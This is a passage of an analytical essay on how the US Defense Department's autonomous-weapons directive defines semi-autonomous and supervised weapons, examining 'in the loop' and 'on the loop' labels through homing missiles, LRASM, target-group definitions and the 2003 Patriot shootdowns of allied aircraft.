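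Work makes the fullest case for placing the decision at the start of the attack, although he does not use it to defend the loop label. He argues that if a person deliberately begins a lawful attack, the attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment even when the weapon completes it without further oversight. Constant supervision would be a burden armies have never imposed, even on unguided weapons. Work gives the example of American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War, half of which landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets. Commanders who had to supervise every guided weapon to the end might go back to less precise ones and cause more harm to civilians. A commentary in Just Security similarly objects that some proposed standards for "meaningful human control" assume far more control than is possible with homing munitions, which every major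 military uses.

These arguments are persuasive as a defence of homing missiles, but they do not show that a person is in the loop during the attack. Work concludes that the Pentagon does not require in-the-loop or on-the-loop control and that the schemes are optional. He thanks Scharre and Horowitz for comments on his draft, so his paper does not independently confirm their views. That connection makes it more significant that he keeps the older meaning of "in the loop" and does not adopt their redefinition, under which any weapon that attacks only human-chosen targets qualifies.

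The comparison with arrows and unguided bombs also leaves out a difference in how the weapons go wrong. A bomb that misses lands near the point the crew aimed at, so the crew can estimate the danger to anything nearby. A homing missile that finds the wrong ship will steer towards it and may hit it squarely, as in the eight simulated hits on neutral ships. Guidance makes most attacks more precise, as Work argues, but it also adds a second point at which the target is determined. A person who fully controls the first point may have no control over the second.

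Gubrud draws a more radical conclusion from this and proposes to call any weapon autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention. His reason is that an onboard computer compares sensor data with a stored description of the target and attacks if the match is good enough. He notes that the threshold can never be certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. If the weapon happens to work as its users intended, "that doesn't make it semi-autonomous. It just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)."

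Gubrud's rule has the advantage that an observer can apply it without knowing what anybody intended, but it puts the ordinary homing missile in the same class as a machine that roams a battlefield looking for victims. Gubrud accepts this and proposes to list the exceptions that a treaty would permit, such as missiles that guide themselves to fixed coordinates. The list would thus bring back the distinctions that he removes from the definition. A treaty would probably still need the Directive's distinction between attacking a particular thing that a person chose and attacking whatever turns up.

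Gubrud writes that human control of such a weapon would require an accountable operator to take deliberate action whenever somebody or something must decide whether sensor data represent the selected target. For the anti-ship Tomahawk, a person would have had to look at the radar contact and approve it between the search and the lock. Such a missile would be in the loop by anyone's definition, but it would need a working data link over hundreds of miles. Work warns, in discussing another weapon, that a link adds cost and new vulnerabilities. The CBU-105 would need its 40 operators. These requirements explain why militaries resist the rule, and existing fire-and-forget missiles are far from meeting them.

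Semi-autonomous weapons do partly fit "in the loop", because a person chooses the particular target of every attack. Someone who launches a loitering munition to find its own targets doesn't make that choice. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites Scharre's book *Army of None* for a similar contrast between semi-autonomous homing missiles and loitering munitions, which Scharre writes search for targets and "decide to engage" them on their own. But an earlier human decision isn't enough to put a person in the loop, because someone also has to activate an autonomous weapon before it can attack. Work applies his principle to both kinds of weapon for this reason.

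The remaining claim is that a person is in the loop if they chose the particular object the missile hits. This meaning is coherent and close to the one Scharre and Horowitz proposed. The truck on the thermal display easily meets this condition. A lock-on-after-launch missile meets it only if the target is still in the basket and the seeker locks on to the right object. The crew will usually find out whether that happened only after the impact, if at all.

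Even when a missile hits the right target, a person might have stopped the attack. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires a missile at it. After a certain distance, the missile's seeker turns on, detects the radar and guides the missile to it. The pilot has no control after launch. If the radar is on the roof of a school or a hospital, the procedures have still worked perfectly, since the only radar in the basket was the one the pilot selected, but a person who could see the building at that point might well have called off the attack. An anti-radar missile such as HARM flies for only a few minutes, and nobody is likely to notice much in that time, but a cruise missile can fly for half an hour or more.

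Readers will probably take "in the loop" to mean that a person gives final approval after the machine has found a target, but nobody does this for a fire-and-forget missile. As a rough guide, the label is adequate when the crew can see the target and the flight lasts seconds. It becomes misleading as flights get longer and targets more mobile, which is also when human control matters most.

Noah Tan's article in Just Security describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected a specific group before launch, as the Directive requires, but that choice no longer makes sense. Tan argues that if the drones now hunt for individual tanks, they have arguably broken the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear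 whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for what they hit.

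## What counts as a target selected by a person

Tan's scattered tanks are hard to classify because the Directive relies on a single human act, selecting the target, and describes it very briefly. The loop labels depend on the same act, both in Human Rights Watch's definitions and in Scharre and Horowitz's, so anyone who can't tell whether a person selected a target can't apply either set of terms.

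### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported around 2019 that the US Army was developing a system for its tanks that could pick out targets and point the gun at them. Such a tank might meet an enemy column, with a gunner who must approve each target before the gun fires. The tank's software could perform every function that the 2012 glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to perform by itself.

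| Function in the 2012 text | What happens in the tank |
|---|---|
| Acquire potential targets | The software finds eight warm objects in the thermal image |
| Track them | It follows each object as it moves |
| Identify them | It labels five as enemy armoured vehicles and three as lorries |
| Cue them to the operator | It draws boxes around the five on the gunner's screen |
| **Select (reserved for a person)** | **The gunner chooses two of the five** |
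| Prioritize selected targets | The software decides which of the two to attack first |
| Time the shot | It fires when the gun is most likely to hit |
| Guide the munition at the end | The round steers itself onto the vehicle |

One of the eight rows is the human step. The list is open-ended, since the text introduces it with "including, but not limited to". The only firm condition is that a human keeps control over the decision to select.

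In the Department of Defense's list, the machine cues *potential* targets but prioritizes *selected* ones, so it puts targets in order after the person has chosen them. Gubrud's summaries of the policy have the machine prioritizing potential targets, which would mean ranking the candidates before the person sees them. The department's open-ended list probably allows this too, but the effect is different. Software that orders two vehicles the gunner has already chosen affects only the sequence of the attack, whereas software that ranks five candidates and shows the gunner the top one affects which vehicle the gunner chooses.

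The text requires the person who selects the target to be an operator, defined as "a person who operates a weapon system". The rule on lost communications adds that the operator must be "authorized" and must have selected the target "previously", but it sets no limit on how long before.

### Approving a target that software has found

Suppose the software ranks the five vehicles and highlights one, and the gunner approves it. The tank is semi-autonomous because a person decided to attack that vehicle. The gunner is in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition because the gun fires only on a human command, and in Work's narrower use of the phrase because the machine stopped and waited for a person before going on. Equating "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop" works better here than for a homing missile that finds its target in flight, because the gunner confirms the target after the software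 has found it.

But neither label indicates how long the gunner looked or what the gunner knew. If the software highlights a new vehicle every five seconds, a gunner who keeps up has five seconds for each decision. The weapon's class would be the same if the gunner had one second or five minutes.

Suppose the software highlights 100 vehicles during a battle, and 90 are enemy vehicles and 10 are something else.

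| How the gunner works | Enemy vehicles approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of attacks that hit the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully but sometimes rejects a real target | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 2.4% |
| Hurries and catches only the obvious mistakes | 90 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 8.2% |
| Approves everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10% |

All three gunners are in the loop, and all three tanks are semi-autonomous. The last gunner adds nothing to the accuracy of the attacks, which would be the same if the software fired by itself. Gubrud calls a weapon "nearly autonomous" if it needs a human only to say "Go", because engineers could easily modify it not to need the signal. He also argues that control is not meaningful if operators "just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability". He proposes an encrypted record of each decision and the data behind it, which would let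 an investigator tell the careful gunner from the one who approves everything.

A person needs information as much as time to select a target. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. That pilot can check the computer's identification against other facts, such as the aircraft's altitude and its response to friend-or-foe signals. A gunner whose screen shows only a box and the word "tank" has no other facts to check, and cannot choose a vehicle that the software did not detect.

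The Directive deals with some of this outside its definitions, by requiring training, appropriate care and an interface that operators can readily understand. The 2012 interface rule requires "traceable feedback on system status", which would show the gunner that the software is working but not necessarily why it identified a vehicle as a tank. In 2023 the Department of Defense added that the technologies and data sources must be transparent to, and explainable by, "relevant personnel", who may or may not include a gunner in the middle of a battle.

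How much judgment is enough remains open. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the standard of "appropriate" judgment as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. That is a fair reason for a policy not to set one number of seconds for every weapon. It also means that an outsider who knows a weapon's class still knows little about the quality of the human decision.

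The problem grows when the software is not part of the weapon. Tan writes that in the war in Iran, AI automated or advised on steps taken before anyone aims a weapon, and that companies now promote AI "agents" that would plan attacks and propose them to commanders. The 2023 Directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Scharre and Horowitz would count the targeting process as part of the weapon system, so the policy would cover such software. If the Department draws the boundary more narrowly, a planning program could propose a hundred targets, an officer could approve the list, and each missile fired at those targets would count as a semi-autonomous weapon with a human-selected target.

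### "Specific target groups" without a definition

Under the 2012 text, an operator can select "specific target groups" as well as individual targets, and selecting a group can leave the choice of individual targets to the machine. In the guided dispensers that Work discusses, each submunition "selects and engages a specific target in the group without human intervention" (CNAS, 2021).

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous can therefore depend on what counts as a group, a term with no entry in the 2012 glossary. An operator might mean a column of tanks that a scout has just seen, all the armour in a valley, or every tank of a certain model. If every tank of a certain model could be a specific group, a person could launch a loitering weapon to hunt for that model over a wide area and still claim to have selected its targets, and the weapon would be semi-autonomous.

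The rest of the glossary counts against this loose reading. Crews of fire-and-forget missiles must use procedures that make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's acquisition basket are those they selected. If they could select "enemy tanks" in general, every enemy tank in the basket would count as selected, and the condition would exclude almost nothing. The word "specific" also suggests particular objects. But Human Rights Watch's 2013 review paraphrased the phrase as "types of targets", so even people who had studied the policy closely could read it loosely.

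### Gubrud's objection

In a 2012 post, written within a week of the Directive's release, Gubrud said that the policy "basically green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons, lethal and nonlethal, "for all targets". He meant that these weapons do not need the senior review that the Directive requires for many autonomous weapons, and that they may attack people, unlike the supervised defensive weapons that are exempt from that review.

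Gubrud argued more fully in 2015 that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, including seeking, detecting and identifying targets. The two classes differ only in that a person selects the semi-autonomous weapon's target. But the directive defines selection only as a "determination" that the weapon is to engage something. It doesn't specify whether the person must describe the target to the weapon by name, location, appearance or behaviour, and it doesn't require the weapon to have found anything when the person decides. A commander could therefore describe a target and send the weapon on "a hunting mission", and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous.

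He adds that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator might qualify. The comparison fits the 1984 film, in which the machine has one named target, Sarah Connor, and kills two other women with the same name before it finds her. Someone had selected an individual, but the machine decided who matched the description.

Scharre and Horowitz reply that the key question is which tasks the human keeps. In their view, a weapon that uses better recognition to hit the target a person chose raises no new issue and may hit fewer wrong targets. They add that, in practice, crews fire homing missiles at a known target rather than sending them to search wide areas, and limit how far and how long the seeker can look so that it finds only the intended target.

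This is a good account of older missiles, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not include their limits on searching. Scharre and Horowitz themselves expect that a weapon may one day recognise a particular tank, ship or aircraft by its unique signature. Such a weapon could search widely and still attack only the vehicle a person chose, provided that its recognition worked. A human choice can thus control a missile either because the missile's search is tightly limited or because the missile is good at recognising its target. The second arrangement puts much more trust in the machine, but the Directive does not distinguish between them.

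Gubrud goes too far when he endorses his colleague Heather Roff's view that autonomous versus semi-autonomous is "a distinction without a difference". His own treaty proposals would forbid any autonomous system from seeking "generic target classes". That rule depends on the difference between attacking a particular thing and attacking a kind of thing, which is close to the line the Pentagon was trying to draw. His objection is most persuasive as a complaint that the 2012 text drew this line too vaguely to stop a weapon from crossing it.

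### The dispute over the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous. In a 2013 test off southern California, a B-1 bomber launched one at a 260-foot unmanned ship. In the *New York Times* article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) wrote that the missile cut communication halfway to its destination and "decided which of three ships to attack". According to DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that first developed the missile, it flew a pre-planned route, switched to autonomous guidance about halfway, detected the moving ship by itself and hit the intended spot.

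Both descriptions can be true, and neither is enough to classify the missile. If the crew had chosen that ship in advance and given the missile a way to recognise it, then "decided" means that the missile distinguished the chosen ship from two others. If the crew had told it to attack the largest ship it found, the missile selected the target. In a second test, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, the bomber sent the missile targeting updates in flight before it switched to autonomous guidance, then "found and verified" its target. Updates make the human choice more recent, but the missile still makes the final match alone.

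The Pentagon said that humans are sufficiently represented in the missile's targeting decisions, according to *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, Gulf News' reprint of Markoff's article. DARPA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, declined to explain how the missile chooses targets because the information is classified. Scharre told Markoff, "It's valid to ask if this crosses the line."

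Lockheed's public material describes the missile as "designed to engage pre-determined targets" (Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Media Kit*). That wording supports the Pentagon's classification but leaves out who determines the targets and how narrowly. *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page by NAVAIR, the Navy command that buys the missile, states that the missile's "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" will let it use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets". So the people who launch the missile can give it a rougher idea of where the target is, and the missile then pinpoints it.

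An older missile failed at that step. Gulf News recounts that in 1988 the Navy test-fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile, which mistook an Indian freighter that had strayed onto the test range for its target. The missile carried no warhead, but it hit the ship's bridge and killed a crew member. The Navy had chosen a target and deliberately fired at it, but the missile was poor at recognising that target.

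LRASM presumably recognises ships much better than a 1988 Harpoon did, but newer versions also rely more on this ability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) describes a variant that has a range of about 1,000 miles, compared with 200 to 300 for the first version, and uses AI to discriminate between targets and coordinate attacks. At the Tomahawk's cruising speed, a 1,000-mile flight would take almost two hours, long enough for a warship at 30 knots to travel some 55 nautical miles.

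The instruction that the crew gives the missile could settle the dispute, but the Pentagon keeps it secret. An instruction to attack a particular ship that somebody has located would justify the semi-autonomous label, but an instruction to find and attack any ship of a certain class would not. Without seeing the instruction, Gubrud can't show that the Pentagon misclassified the missile, and the public can't check the classification.

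### The 2023 definition

The reissued Directive defines a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets" and gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. By excluding a general class of targets and a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", it rules out the loosest reading of the 2012 phrase.

So an operator who launches a weapon to find any tank of a certain model has not selected a target. This answers one of Gubrud's questions, whether a person can specify a target by type. It also brings the semi-autonomous class closer to the ordinary meaning of "in the loop", since the person must have particular objects in mind.

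The definition leaves other questions open. "All the tanks in this valley" is not a type, but it may not be a discrete group either, especially if more tanks can drive in. The glossary sets no maximum group size and does not specify whether the operator must know how many targets the group contains. The examples are all vehicles, but the definition does not exclude people, so a particular squad of soldiers would presumably qualify. Because a group consists of *potential* targets, the machine may still choose among them.

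Groups of targets that can't move are the easiest case. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, the operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path and identify and prioritize targets even after losing the radio signal. A row of parked bombers will probably be unchanged a minute later, so the operator's choice still applies while the drone finishes the attack alone.

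### When the formation scatters

Tan's tanks are a harder case because the brigade selected a formation, as one of the Pentagon's examples allows, but that formation no longer exists when the drones arrive.

A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the tanks can go in any direction, they may be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain other enemy tanks, perhaps of the same model. The drones could treat any tank of that model as a member of the formation, but that would be attacking by type, which the 2023 definition excludes. They could attack only tanks that they recognise as having been in the formation, but then somebody would need to have tracked each tank as it left, or the tanks would need some marking or signature that the software can match. Otherwise the drones could break off the attack, or send pictures back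 and let an operator choose again, in which case the operator would be approving targets as the tank gunner does.

An attack on a tank from a different unit might be lawful, since enemy tanks are generally legitimate targets, but it would still fall outside what the brigade selected. Whether the drones' targets are lawful is a separate question from which class the drones belong to.

Tan doubts that confining the search to the area where the swarm was sent would solve the problem. Scharre points out in his notes on the reissued Directive that the requirement to finish an attack within the intended time, or else stop or consult an operator, now also covers the intended area. This rule would stop a drone that wandered beyond the area the commander had in mind. But a tank inside the area may never have belonged to the formation, and a commander might intend the drones to pursue the tanks for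 10 kilometres in every direction.

A more useful rule would require a person to select targets again whenever the group breaks up or the weapon can no longer tell its members from other vehicles. Militaries would object that tanks scatter under attack, and that jamming often cuts the link an operator would need. Under the rule, some drones would therefore have to abandon attacks that might have succeeded.

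Tan wants the Pentagon to use the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 to clarify how tightly bound a group must be. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with a broader concern, asking how the Department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

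### From "determination" to "identification"

The 2023 reissue also changed the definition of target selection, from the "determination" to engage a particular target or group in 2012 to the "identification" of a target or group "for engagement". A determination is a decision, while an identification may be either a decision or an act of recognition, which machines routinely perform.

Under the older wording, defenders of homing missiles have a good answer to Gubrud. They can reply that the crew determined that the ship was to be attacked and the seeker merely recognised it. This answer is weaker under the newer wording, because a seeker that picks a ship out of its radar picture and steers towards it has, in a fairly ordinary sense, identified a target for engagement. The reissue also describes the guided munitions it covers as "capable of automated target selection", whereas the earlier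 text described munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets".

The scattered tanks show how the change in wording could affect a classification. Suppose a drone finds a lone tank and its software concludes that the tank belonged to the formation. Under the 2012 wording, a lawyer could argue that the commander had already determined that this tank was to be attacked, so the drone was only carrying out the order and remained semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 wording, a lawyer could argue that the drone selected the tank by identifying it for engagement, and was therefore acting as an autonomous weapon.

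Other parts of the text make it unlikely that the drafters intended such a large change. Both versions class fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, which would make no sense if every lock by a seeker counted as selection. Both also allow the machine to identify potential targets while a person keeps control over "the decision to select", so selection still requires a decision. The drafters may only have wanted plainer English.

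The 2023 definition blurs a distinction that the 2012 glossary kept fairly clear, between a machine that identifies targets and a person who selects them. A tank gunner's software identifies vehicles and offers them for attack. Under the 2012 definition, no target has been selected until the gunner decides to attack it. The 2023 definition leads to the same conclusion only if "for engagement" means that somebody has already decided to attack, which the glossary does not spell out.

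## Supervised as "on the loop": defensive systems that fire without approval

The tank gunner approves each target before the gun fires. A warship's crew may not have time for that when several missiles are coming at them, so they can let a defensive weapon pick targets and fire by itself while somebody watches. Under the Directive this is a human-supervised autonomous weapon system, and in loop language it has a human "on the loop". These two terms match more closely than the other two pairs.

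The Phalanx gun in automatic mode meets both definitions. It selects targets and fires under the oversight of a sailor who can override it, as Human Rights Watch's definition requires, and its designers gave the sailor a way to end an engagement, as the Directive requires. The same is true of C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Two larger systems that launch missiles, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, can also work this way. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, and notes that states have fielded such weapons for decades.

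Specialists in how people work with machines use the label in much the same way. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) treats "on-the-loop control" as another name for supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals, monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. The paper appeared in a CNAS series with a preface by Scharre, so Hawley's usage is not wholly independent of the Directive's drafters. But supervisory control is a much older concept than the Directive, and Hawley was applying it to Patriot in Army reports years before 2012.

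### One engagement in automatic mode

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station in a van and a set of missile launchers. It can operate in semi-automatic or automatic mode. The table shows the steps of one engagement in automatic mode, based on Hawley's account of the decision cycle.

| Stage | What the system does | What the operator sees | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
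| Detect and classify | The radar finds an object, and the computer uses its flight profile to classify it | A symbol for a type of aircraft or missile | Compare the symbol with outside information |
| Judge | The computer applies its rules for what counts as a threat | The track and the classification | Question the classification |
| Launch | The system fires unless somebody halts it | A track that the system is about to engage | Halt the engagement |
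| Flight | The missile flies to the target | The missile and target converging | Abort the missile |
| Next target | The system moves on to the next track that meets its rules | Further symbols | Keep the launchers from firing again |

The Patriot's semi-automatic mode differs from its automatic mode only at the launch stage. If the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode. Hawley calls the semi-automatic mode an "operator-in-the-loop system", which agrees with Human Rights Watch's label and with the Directive's condition that a person select the target.

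A gun offers fewer chances to intervene, because the Phalanx sailor can stop it before or during a burst but can't abort bullets already fired. An Aegis crew can set rules in advance that describe a threat, and the system can then fire at tracks that match them. Much of the human judgment there goes into writing the rules and deciding when to switch them on.

An operator who can stop a system may still have little control over how it fights. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence how the computer runs the battle. Patriot's engineers took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, where few other objects could confuse it. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of aircraft, many of them friendly.

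### Watching a weapon and being able to stop it in time

The Directive's definition of "supervised" requires a design that lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Human Rights Watch's definition of "on the loop" requires a person who oversees the weapon and can override it, but sets no deadline for the override. A person may therefore be on the loop and still be too slow to prevent the damage. If the weapon's design made a timely response impossible, it would not qualify as human-supervised.

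Conversely, a weapon with an excellent override remains a supervised weapon while its operator is asleep, even though nobody is then on the loop in any useful sense. Falling asleep would breach other provisions of the 2012 text, on training and appropriate care, but it would not change the weapon's subclass.

The glossary does not define "unacceptable levels of damage". Its entry for unintended engagements mentions unacceptable collateral damage, meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The word "levels" suggests a running total, so if a gun hits a friendly aircraft and the sailor switches it off before it hits a second, a lawyer could argue that the override worked as designed. The pilot's family would not call that damage acceptable, but a commander planning to defend a ship with 300 people aboard might accept a small risk of it.

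### A time budget for the veto

Simple arithmetic shows how little time a supervisor may have. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon.

Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second, a ship's radar first detects it 6 kilometres away, and the ship's gun must open fire by the time the missile is 2 kilometres away. The missile covers the 4 kilometres in between in about 13 seconds. In that time the computer has to establish a track, and the operator has to notice it, decide whether it is hostile and act. If the computer needs 3 seconds, the operator has about 10.

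| Missile speed | First seen at | Must fire by | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 6 km | 2 km | 13 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 6 km | 2 km | 4 seconds |
| 300 m/s | 20 km | 2 km | 60 seconds |

In the first case, an operator who takes 10 seconds over each missile has time to approve only one shot, even if two missiles arrive together. A gun that needs 4 seconds per missile and fires without approval could open fire on three in the same time. This is why navies want an automatic mode, and why the Directive permits supervised weapons against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

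A supervisor could have at most those 13 seconds to veto. There is no reason for a weapon in automatic mode to wait until the last moment. If it fires as soon as its rules are met, for example at 5 kilometres, the supervisor has a little over 3 seconds. Designers could build in a pause for the human, but the pause would use up time the weapon needs for its other targets.

Suppose the system is firing at friendly aircraft by mistake. It engages one track every 4 seconds, and the operator takes 10 seconds to notice the mistake and shut the system down. The system completes two or three engagements in that time, depending on where it was in its cycle when the delay began. With a 30-second delay, it completes seven or eight.

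Ten seconds is optimistic for a supervisor who does not know what the machine is doing. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators surrounded by alarms took eight minutes to discover one wrongly closed valve and more than two hours to find another stuck open. Scharre argues that supervisors can't take the right action if they don't understand how a system is behaving and why. Air-defence crews watch for a much narrower set of problems than the plant's operators did, so they should usually do better, but they have only seconds to act.

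### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. According to Scharre, a person had to approve the first shot, while the battery that fired the second was in automatic mode.

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars. The crew's equipment queried the object electronically to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

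The British board listed several contributory causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles available worldwide rather than on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft were using.

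The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a cause, meaning that the crew was cut off from the wider picture. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Anyone who read "autonomous" in the Directive's later sense would wrongly conclude that the machine had fired by itself.

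Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British summary gives about one minute and adds that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different stretches of the engagement. With a minute, a sceptical crew could have waited a little, but the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

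US Central Command judged the crew less harshly. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that the aircraft was misidentified because its transponder failed. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it also found fault with the rules.

### The F/A-18

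After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned the launchers to "ready".

On 2 April, a Patriot unit reported a ballistic missile, which in Hawley's account was a false track produced by radar interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and apparently locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

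Central Command's public summary gives a different account. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement made all of them more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

The difference affects which loop label fits. If Central Command is right, a person chose to attack a particular track, and the operators were in the loop but misidentified it. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire, and the system launched because an officer had forgotten or did not know which mode it was in. Hawley's account is probably closer to what happened. He had read documents from the military inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, and he explains how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile, which the summary, as the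 Post noted, does not. A short public summary might easily have described an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. But Hawley's 2007 report describes the jet as "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile", which is nearer to Central Command's version. Scharre also places the battery in automatic mode, but he relied partly on correspondence with Hawley.

Even a specialist like Scharre uses the labels loosely. He describes the second battery as in "auto-fire" mode, but a few pages later writes that "humans were in the loop for both engagements". Under the definitions he had published with Horowitz a year earlier, a human supervising a weapon that fires by itself is on the loop. He presumably meant that people were involved in both engagements.

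The operators also had a last chance to prevent the second loss, that of the F/A-18, because they could abort the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought that the battalion officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, because he doubts that the crew knew what they had fired at. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### What the investigators concluded

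The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, thought Patriot had done its main job well. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and no missile did any damage.

It was much more critical of how the system treated friendly aircraft. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days when those nine missiles arrived, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

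Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so those two losses made up 18% of them. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the share would have been about 2%. The same system can be a reasonable choice against a mass attack and a dangerous one in a sky full of friendly aircraft, even though the Directive's class and the loop label are the same in both situations.

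The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, and Hawley's 2007 report quotes its advice that Patriot should move from a fully automated philosophy towards a "man-in-the-loop" one. But a crew that was already in the loop had approved the shot at the Tornado, so returning to semi-automatic mode would not have been enough. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgment, and concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a deadly system.

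Hawley concludes that people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and that it is often unreasonable to expect this of them. The general who asked him to study the losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement for human control satisfied if a "warm body" sat at the console. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

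Later tests support his pessimism. The Army upgraded Patriot's software to correct problems seen in Iraq and changed parts of the training. When a unit tested the new version in 2006, Hawley's team found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The team also judged the unit's training inadequate, so the result is weaker evidence of what a well-prepared crew could do.

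Some researchers think that focusing on crews overlooks decisions made earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contribute to accidents. Its cases include the Patriot losses and the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes*. ARI similarly holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. These arguments favour the Directive's approach of testing the design rather than checking whether somebody is present. They also suggest that the test should cover what the operator can understand, as well as whether the operator has a means of intervening.

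Crews can fail badly even when no automatic mode is in use. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, also an Aegis ship, fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness". A captain who lacked that awareness would also be poor at vetoing a computer's mistaken shots.

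### Automatic or autonomous?

Campaigners disagreed about whether these defences belong in the autonomous class. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch called Phalanx, C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome "automatic weapons defense systems". It borrowed a distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who describes an automatic machine as one that carries out a pre-programmed sequence of moves "in a structured environment". An autonomous weapon would operate more freely and in less predictable surroundings, so it would be harder to control.

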